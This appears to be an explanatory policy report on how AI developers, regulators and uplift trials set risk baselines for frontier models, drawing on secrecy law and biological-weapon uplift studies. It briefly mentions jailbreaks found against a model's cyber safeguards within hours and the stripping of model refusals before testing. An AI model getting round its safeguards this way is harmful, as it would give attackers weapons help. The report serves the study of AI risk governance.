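Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a system that detects and blocks jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. In a letter, he reportedly added that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and collaborate on future releases.

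### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

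The limited preview began on 26 June and the public release followed on 9 July. During the preview or shortly before it, the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across the model's cyber safeguards "within hours". OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and did not want such government control of access to become the norm.

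### Whether rival models played a part

The public explanations for lifting the limits concern safeguards and testing. In their reported statements, officials never cited the availability of a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic made that argument on 12 June, but the government kept its restrictions for another 18 days, until the new blocking system was ready. This is only weak evidence against baseline drift, because officials may have had reasons they did not publish.

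The timing also gives little support to the idea that a rival pushed the government to end the restrictions. Around the time they ended, the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 announced a tool that it said was equal to Mythos. But Moonshot didn't release Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight challenger that summer, until 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz. By then both American models were public, and Kimi generally did not match them. Officials could have expected such a model, but none of their statements shows that they acted on that expectation.

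Fable's return might have made it harder to hold back GPT-5.6, which was released publicly eight days later. The reports do not document this either, and OpenAI had said from the start that the preview would be temporary.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a regular process instead of case-by-case decisions. President Trump had ordered a framework for voluntary government review on 2 June, and the White House finished it in August but had no plans to publish it. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wants more American ones. If so, the government reviews only models that their developers could still withdraw, since open weights cannot be recalled after release. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether reviewers compare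 a closed model with the open-weight models already available.

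## Secrecy law when classified information is already public

Under US export rules, posting unclassified technology online generally ends the control on it, but under secrecy law a classified document stays classified after a newspaper prints it, until an authorised official decides otherwise. A leak therefore cannot lower the official standard by itself, but officials may end up guarding information that anyone can already read.

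### What a leak changes

Most classified information in the United States falls under *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009). Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and they can describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under section 1.1(c), classified information "shall not be declassified automatically as a result of any unauthorized disclosure". The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the system. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

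A leak does not automatically declassify information, but officials must declassify information once it no longer meets the standards for classification. They might decide that the leak has already done all the damage that further disclosure could do. That decision belongs to the official who classified the information, or to a successor, a supervisor or someone with delegated authority.

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear secrets. It kept the category of Restricted Data, which Congress had created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate energy. Under the section of the Act reproduced in govinfo's *Classification and declassification of Restricted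 Data*, information leaves the category only when officials determine that publishing it would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

The department's regulations (eCFR, *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, as of August 2026) also rule out automatic declassification after a leak. But if the leak is authoritative or credible enough, a senior official will consider declassifying the information.

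Publication can keep officials from classifying information, but it cannot by itself declassify information that is already classified. According to the eCFR, officials deciding whether to classify new information must ask whether it is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole classification system less credible.

| What happens | Information under the executive order | Restricted Data |
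|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks it | It stays classified | It stays classified, but a credible leak prompts a review |
| A private person works it out independently | The order does not apply unless the government controls the information | It can be secret, but the energy secretary or deputy secretary must decide this in writing |
| Years pass | It becomes declassified on a set date, normally within 25 years | There is no set date, but the department reviews its classification guides at least every five years |

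The second row shows how far the Atomic Energy Act reaches. In a 1979 brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, government lawyers argued that nuclear weapons data were "classified at birth", even if they were a writer's original work.

### Silence and official acknowledgement

People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or add to anything in the open literature that they suspect is still classified. The eCFR explains that a comment can do further damage by confirming that the information is accurate or classified. An official who corrects one error in an article implies that the rest is right. Officials also cannot deny only the false reports, because readers would take their silence about any other report as confirmation.

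Courts apply similar reasoning when someone argues that a secret is already out. In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), a case about a book by a former CIA officer, a federal appeals court held that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. The court reasoned that readers distrust reports from uncertain sources but tend to believe an official in a position to know.

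In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), another appeals court set out a three-part test for claims that the government must release records because it has already acknowledged their contents. The earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information requested, must match it, and must have been official and documented.

The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA had held Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee, at a secret prison in Poland. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court nevertheless let the government block testimony on the subject from two former CIA contractors. The majority reasoned that confirmation from people who had worked for the agency could still do harm because foreign intelligence services rely on the United States to keep its promises of secrecy.

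Officials can lose this protection by speaking publicly about the subject. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records on drone strikes. The president and other senior officials had said so much about the strikes that the court found it implausible that the agency had no interest in them. The CIA could no longer refuse to confirm that it had records, but the ruling did not require it to release them.

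### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and little scientific training. He had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, and he wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear weapons.

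On 27 February the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

On 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stopped publication while the case continued. He wrote in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) that he knew of no earlier order of this kind against a publication in American history.

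The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but claimed the power to classify even public information if someone combined it into something that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It argued that the danger came from explaining together certain concepts that nobody had published together before.

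Warren compared the article with the public literature and found vital concepts in it that the literature lacked. He also took into account that other people could not necessarily have assembled it, because Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though he did not think anyone could use it to build a bomb at home, since that takes a large industry. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test.

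Warren assessed marginal risk against a realistic baseline. He did not treat facts scattered across many publications as equivalent to a correct account in one place. Similarly, a language model may add to the risk even if each fact in its answer is already on the internet, because it can find and connect the facts for someone who could not. The current executive order has a related rule that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone.

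Warren also relied on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously restrict free speech, but that error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. The appeals court that kept Defense Distributed's gun files offline during its lawsuit similarly reasoned that publication could not be undone.

### The reports on the library shelves

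The magazine soon had better evidence that the information was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports on nuclear weapons, which had then been on open shelves in the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all the concepts in dispute. The government removed the reports when it discovered the error, and the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

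Warren refused on 15 June. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had obtained the information. But he ruled that the government's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain as a matter of law, and that nobody had shown that the injunction was ineffective. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as too vague and speculative.

Warren relied on *Knopf*, but its reasoning fits the newspaper articles much better than the library reports. A reader might doubt a journalist's guess, but had little reason to doubt an official weapons report in a government library. Warren's stronger argument was that an earlier release should not bind the government if further release would endanger national security. Under that rule, one official's careless release does not set the standard for everyone. But the rule does not show how much more harm the article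 could do, which depends on who had already read the reports.

### Publication elsewhere

The lawsuit helped confirm what Morland had written. In April, a group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government's court filings had tacitly acknowledged that his account was substantially correct, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. The department classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley, *The Daily Californian*, printed it in June.

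Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote a letter to another senator about how much he had deduced from public sources, and sent copies to several newspapers. The department classified the letter too and obtained a court order against *The Daily Californian*. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, which had a circulation of 11,398, printed the letter in an extra edition, as Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* describes.

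The next day, the government gave up trying to stop publication, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

The letter's publication did not declassify anything. The Justice Department said that it might still bring criminal charges, and did not rule them out until a year later. But publication ended the case for an injunction, because an injunction is useful only while it can prevent some harm. The government could therefore keep its rule about what was secret while accepting that an injunction could no longer help enforce it.

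The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October without ruling on Warren's reasoning, which left the law unsettled (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions, but a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts.

### Taking back what officials have released

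Proper official release is much harder to undo. Under section 1.7(c) of Obama's order, an agency may reclassify information that officials have declassified and released "under proper authority" only if the agency head approves in writing, document by document, to prevent significant and demonstrable damage. The agency must also be reasonably able to recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. Under the implementing regulations, this means that officials must know and be able to contact most of the people who hold the information, and must be able to retrieve every form of it from them.

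The law takes account of irreversibility when information has been officially released. An agency might recover a report that it sent to three researchers, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded. Published model weights would almost certainly be impossible to recover too. Official release therefore works as a ratchet once copies have spread, but a leak does not change the information's legal status, however many copies exist.

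The wording leaves agencies a way around these conditions. An agency can argue that nobody with proper authority ever declassified a record, so it is correcting an error rather than reclassifying anything. Agencies relied on that argument for the withdrawals at the National Archives.

### The withdrawals at the National Archives

In the mid-1990s a new order sped up the declassification of old records. Several agencies complained that the National Archives had opened some of their secrets without consulting them, and began to remove records from the open shelves. Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, noticed that documents he had copied years earlier had disappeared. In February 2006 Aid and the National Security Archive, a private research group, made the removals public. They estimated that about 9,500 documents, or more than 55,000 pages, had been withdrawn.

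Some of the withdrawn documents were decades old and already in print. One document, from 1948, described a CIA plan to drop leaflets from balloons over communist countries. The State Department had published that document in its history of American foreign policy. The Archives had also signed secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force that helped hide the reason for the withdrawals.

In an audit published that April, ISOO found that agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 publicly available records since 1995. It examined a sample of 1,353 and concluded that 64 percent clearly met the standards for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. If the sample was representative, agencies wrongly withdrew about 6,000 records, and as many as 9,000 if the questionable ones also failed the standards.

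The audit partly supports both sides. Most of the records contained information that still qualified as secret, so the Archives had released things it should not have. But ISOO criticised agencies for using too little judgement about whether withdrawing such records would do any good. In one review, the CIA removed purely unclassified records to disguise which ones it was trying to protect.

The Archives had stopped further withdrawals in March, during the audit. Under the guidelines that followed, agencies had to consider alternatives such as removing only a few passages before they withdrew a record, and the public would learn how many records were withdrawn. The 2009 order added stricter rules for reclassifying a document that the Archives has made available to the public. When an agency head wants to do so, the Archivist suspends access to the document, but the director of ISOO must approve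 the reclassification. The agency can appeal the director's decision to the president.

### How the law stops a leak from lowering the standard

Secrecy law distinguishes between information that people can obtain and information that officials treat as released. If a leak counted as an official release, an employee who disagreed with keeping something secret could declassify it by giving it to a reporter. Colleagues could then discuss it openly and supply the missing details, and the next leak would start from a higher baseline of public information.

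An AI developer could likewise acknowledge that a competitor's published weights already help people make weapons and still count its own equally capable model as dangerous. OpenAI's marginal risk clause partly separates the two judgments, since it can change the required safeguards but not the High threshold. Meta's and Microsoft's rules, as of October 2025, did not separate them.

Part of the argument for official silence does not apply to AI. Silence protects a leaked secret by leaving readers unsure whether it is accurate, but anyone who downloads a model can test whether it works. But the argument against letting the least careful party set the standard is stronger for AI. An official usually decides whether to release the same information that has already leaked, while a developer decides whether to release a new model, which may be more capable than those already public.

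### The case against guarding what everyone can read

The most direct objection is that the rule can cause harm without preventing any. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. After the leak, the White House told federal employees not to read the material on unclassified government computers without authorisation. Foreign intelligence services could read all of it, so the ban mainly left American officials knowing less than the public did.

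The rule also lets the government control what counts as known. Officials can brief reporters anonymously when a secret makes them look good, and refuse to confirm it when someone sues. In his *Zubaydah* dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that judges should not have to ignore what they know as citizens. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely prove a motive.

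Pointless secrets can weaken the protection of real ones, because people take classification markings less seriously. The Restricted Data rules account for this danger when officials classify something new, but a leak can create the same danger by making an old secret widely known.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper reports that agencies made 58,501 original decisions to classify information in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, in which people marked new documents because they repeated existing secrets. With roughly 840 derivative decisions for each original one, a fact that stays classified after it becomes public can keep creating work for years. Harper proposes that Congress set the standards by law and that agencies spend an amount equal to 10 percent of their classification costs on declassification.

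These objections are strongest for old records and for facts that are widely known and well confirmed. They are weaker for a subject like Morland's in March 1979, when the public literature was incomplete and readers could not tell which parts of it were right. Prompt review could separate the two kinds of case without making declassification depend on leaks. But in August 2026 the panel that hears final appeals over declassification had more than 1,200 cases waiting, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines.

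## Risk thresholds tied to the technology of a fixed year

A few AI rules leave newer AI models out of the baseline, much as officials applying secrecy law still treat leaked information as secret. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 for one kind of danger, and Anthropic compares its models with the AI of 2023 for another. California and New York disregard what other AI models can tell people, whatever the year.

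### OpenAI's comparison with 2021

OpenAI classes a model as High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, it excludes rival chatbots and other tools that appeared later. OpenAI does not explain the choice of year in the passage that sets the threshold. 2021 was the last full year before ChatGPT came out, although some people already had access to GPT-3.

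OpenAI also uses the year in its test for which dangers to track. A danger qualifies only if people could not already cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools and resources ("e.g., available as of 2021"). If the test counted frontier AI as an existing tool, OpenAI could stop tracking biological weapons once enough other models could help make them.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the fixed year is 2024. A model can reach Critical, the higher threshold, by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. A fixed year matters because the acceleration may come gradually. If research sped up by 50 percent every year, it would be about five times as fast after four years, but a company that compared each year only with the previous one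 would measure just a 1.5-fold increase each time.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks does not specify a baseline year. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, so if an open-weight model has already removed a bottleneck, OpenAI could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists. The Critical threshold is harder to loosen this way because it mostly describes what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based its warning that Astra might reach this level on the company's own tests and on expert assessments, with no comparison to rival models.

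### Anthropic's first exclusion and its later year

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic defined its safety levels by risk relative to a baseline "excluding other advanced AI systems". The baseline included resources such as search engines and textbooks.

This baseline could still move. Anthropic said it might lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not count the effects of other companies' language models. It added that even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to pose one.

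Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to a year instead. A model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, when that work would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

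The example freezes AI but not the rest of science, so the imagined team could use a new technique that biologists publish in 2026. The example also includes GPT-4 and Claude 2, which the first policy would have left out. That probably makes little difference, since Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

A bigger weakness is that the year is only an example, so Anthropic could compare a model with the AI of 2025 without rewriting the policy. The policy also states no baseline for its separate threshold for known weapons, which covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training.

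### The exclusion in state laws

California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information from a model if the public can get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The exclusion therefore depends on the type of source, not its date, so the list of risks a developer must consider can shrink when a new textbook comes out but not when a new AI model does.

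In its list of amendments to the bill, a California Legislature analysis describes the exclusion more loosely, as covering information also found in "a publicly available source". If a downloadable model counted as such a source, as a company could have argued under that wording, every open-weight release would have widened the exclusion. The exclusion's reference to foundation models prevents this.

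The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion. It defines a foundation model as one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. That definition has no minimum size, but the Act's duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An open-weight model below that threshold, such as Kimi K2.5 by Epoch AI's estimate, therefore falls outside those duties, but developers still cannot cite it to excuse a larger model that is covered.

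New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does most of Illinois's SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law's definitions closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably has the same exclusion.

The exclusion covers only information that a model gives people, so it does not apply to a cyberattack that a model carries out itself or to a model that escapes its developer's control. The requirement of a substantially similar form narrows it further. For example, no journal would contain a model's diagnosis of what went wrong in one person's experiment.

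However, people can copy a model's answers onto a website, and a company could then argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model. The laws do not address this directly. Anthropic's first policy handled this better because it ruled out the *effects* of other language models. OpenAI's date also rules out such text, since nobody had posted it by 2021.

### One model under four tests

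Suppose a company plans to release a closed model in December 2026. A month earlier, another developer published the weights of a model with the same abilities and no working safeguards. The table shows the result of each test for four of the new model's abilities. The moving baseline includes the open-weight model.

| What the new model can do | OpenAI's High threshold (tools of 2021) | Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold (AI of 2023) | California and New York | Moving baseline |
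|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coach a novice through making a known weapon | Crosses it | Does not apply | Counts as a risk | Adds nothing |
| Explain a method for a known weapon that scientists published in 2025 | Probably crosses it, if the method is enough for a novice | Does not apply | Excluded | Adds nothing |
| Repeat instructions that someone copied from the open-weight model onto a website | Crosses it, if they are enough for a novice | Does not apply | Unclear | Adds nothing |
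| Replace a leading specialist in designing a new weapon | Does not apply, but Critical may | Crosses it | Counts as a risk | Adds nothing |

The two baselines can give very different results, as invented numbers for the first row show. If 4 novices in 100 would succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with the open-weight model and 21 with the new model, the gain is 17 percentage points under OpenAI's test and 1 under the moving baseline. The success rate with 2021 tools would be hard to measure, because a trial held today would have to limit people to those tools.

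The second row shows a drawback of fixing a date. By 2026 a novice could read the published method without any AI, so withholding it from the model's users might achieve little. Under OpenAI's test, the risk may still be attributed to the model, because nobody had the method in 2021. The state laws are more sensible in this case but weaker in the third row, where the public text exists only because of another AI model.

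As the last row shows, OpenAI's framework fixes a comparison year for the lower threshold but not for the higher one, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert" to develop a new biological weapon. Without a fixed year, a company could argue that experts who already have the open-weight model don't need the new one to enable them. The argument matters because the framework calls for a halt to further development at this level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

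None of these tests gives a figure for how much help is too much. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" assistance, Anthropic's requires a model that can stand in for a specialist, and the state laws require a "material" risk. Fixing the baseline keeps the comparison from drifting, but a company could still come to require more help before calling it meaningful.

### A recognised danger with weaker safeguards

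OpenAI's High threshold and its marginal risk clause are in the same document. In the imagined case, the new model would still count as High, because the open-weight release cannot change what people had in 2021. But OpenAI could cite that release to justify weaker safeguards for the new model, provided it met the clause's conditions.

Fixing the year is still somewhat useful. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing information about the safeguards on any model above High, so outsiders could compare those safeguards with the ones on earlier models.

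Under Anthropic's first policy, a model's safety level determined its safeguards, and other companies' models could not lower that level. Version 2.0 weakened this rule with its exception for careless competitors. Under version 3.4, when a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to use protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, whatever its competitors do.

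The state laws also largely let developers decide how to respond to the risks they find. New York's Act requires a large developer to describe how it applies safeguards to those risks, but sets no minimum level. The Act also lets a developer argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm. A developer cannot leave a risk out of its assessment just because a rival's model poses the same risk, but it might still blame the rival after a disaster.

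### Whether the anchors have moved

OpenAI has so far kept 2021 as the baseline year for its threshold, and it repeated the wording in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. But the risk level below that threshold has no baseline year. It covers models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and both now include a great deal of text that AI models wrote.

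Anthropic has changed its baseline several times. It replaced the original exclusion with a 2023 baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum described in 2025. By April 2026, neither weapons threshold in version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a year. That version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

In May, Anthropic rewrote the novel-weapons threshold, and the current text has the year 2023 in its footnote. The rewrite lowered the required scale of harm to roughly that of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But it also raised the required ability from helping a team to replacing a rare specialist. Anthropic said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Its changelog does not record the removal or the return of the year.

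In July, Anthropic added a historical comparison to its threshold for automated AI research. To meet the threshold, progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI gave significant help. This can only make the threshold harder to reach, so adding a fixed reference point does not always make a rule stricter.

From January, New York will require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI replaced 2021 with a later year in the framework it uses for these laws, it would probably have to explain why. Anthropic could start using a later year than 2023 without changing any text, so it might never have to explain the change.

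## Uplift trials and the choice of control group

In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to people who have an AI model and to a control group that does not, and compare the results. Ideally, they assign people to the groups at random, so that neither group starts out more skilled, and keep the graders from knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, or their ratio.

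The control group's tools set the baseline. If researchers allow search engines and ordinary websites but block AI, they measure uplift against an anchored baseline. If they give the control group the best model already available, the baseline moves with each release. To test a model against the technology of 2021 or 2023, as some safety frameworks require, researchers have to reproduce that year's conditions, which gets harder over time.

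### Two uplifts from one trial

Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the model could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan, which experts at Deloitte graded. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards, either Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

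The average score was 25 percent in the control group, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift over the internet alone was therefore about 2.5 (63/25). If another company had already released a model as good as Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had used the Sonnet group as its control, the uplift for the same plans would have been 1.5 (63/42).

Anthropic used the internet-only comparison. It had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 would add significant risk. It considered its result too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. An uplift of 1.5 would have made those safeguards harder to justify.

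A higher control score also lowers the maximum possible ratio. The LessWrong post *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent, so no model could have reached Anthropic's upper figure. A reply quoted in the post concedes that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". With a control score of 42 percent, even perfect plans would give an uplift of 2.4, which is below 2.8. A developer that changes its control group without revising its threshold can therefore end up with a threshold that no model can reach.

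The groups were small, and Anthropic gives margins of 13 points for the control and Opus groups and 11 for the Sonnet group. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift from Opus 4 compared with the internet alone could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial what the margins represent. The 21-point gap between Opus and Sonnet could easily be due to chance if they are standard errors, but probably is not if they show how much individual scores varied.

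Using the same kind of control group each time reveals a trend. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between plans written with AI and plans written with the internet alone. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.53 for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53 for Opus 4. If Anthropic had compared Opus 4 only with Sonnet 3.7, the uplift would have been about 1.65, and the longer rise would have been easy to miss.

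### From written plans to the laboratory

Someone who can write a good plan may be unable to carry it out. Early laboratory trials were too small to settle how much AI helps with the practical work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company ran one with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift. The tasks were basic, and even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, which compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone. That pilot was also too small for a significant result, but the researchers argue that watching how people use AI can show where controls might limit misuse.

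*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial run by the research group Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five laboratory tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. In one group, 77 novices could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

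Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they stopped. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated an uplift of about 1.4 on a typical task, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

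The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the success rate they saw in the control group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the records. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices in a computer-only design step. Their laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable design, and 12 succeeded in the practical work. The success rate may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12/29) instead of 21 percent (12/56). Both bad advice from the models and a lack of practical skill had held people back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models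 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the same trial might show more uplift today.

### Trials on computer tasks

Models of the same generation helped much more with work that people could do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 percent range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that the experts had taken. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people who used them more skilfully might gain more.

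*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares these results with Active Site's and suggests that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The choice of task can therefore matter as much as the choice of control group.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The trial had three groups, 527 teams and 67 expert graders. Uplift was below the chosen threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biology caused the least concern. This need not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a model can raise people's scores several-fold and still leave them below a given threshold.

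### Control groups that already have AI

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which twenty novices had five hours to plan, in writing, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten could use only Reflection AI's new model, Beam. The other ten, the control group, could use only Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model from Moonshot.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded from this trial and other tests that Beam's contribution was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

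It also concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The scores partly support this, since an internet-only group could not have scored below zero. But the groups were too small to rule out a danger that depends on a few successful people. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would include no such person about 35 percent of the time. The Kimi user who scored 56 may be an example, but Reflection AI had no internet-only group to show whether someone could score that high without AI.

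Beam's refusals may also have lowered its score. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi refused no more than 35.9 percent. Attackers could remove those refusals. Anthropic removed refusals for its own trial, and OpenAI did the same before testing gpt-oss, but Reflection AI does not mention doing so in its account of its trial.

An older model can be the right control for estimating how much a new model accelerates research that already uses AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program used in AI training, with help from either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable took about 4.4 hours to reach what people with Opus reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This comparison does not measure how much faster people work than they would without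 AI.

In principle, researchers could multiply the results of such comparisons to get the total uplift. In Anthropic's trial, the Sonnet 4 group scored 1.68 times as high as the internet group, and the Opus 4 group scored 1.5 times as high as the Sonnet 4 group, for a total of about 2.5. With separate trials, this works only if the tasks, graders and participants are comparable, and even then the errors from each trial accumulate.

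### Why an internet-only control group decays

Anthropic said in 2025 that it compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative. A novice can now open a chatbot as easily as a search engine, so the same reasoning would favour a control group with access to AI. Researchers who want to compare against the internet alone have to deliberately exclude AI.

Search engines now answer many questions with AI. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI-written summaries. But the websites it lists also contain AI-written text, which is much harder to filter out.

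Participants also bring knowledge they have already gained from AI. Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. Banning AI during a trial cannot remove that knowledge, and a ban is hard to enforce at home. Four of Active Site's 76 control participants admitted occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out secret use, but most people doing the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat.

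A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found complete questions from two published tests online. If researchers repeat a trial after its answers have spread, the control group may score higher without being any more capable.

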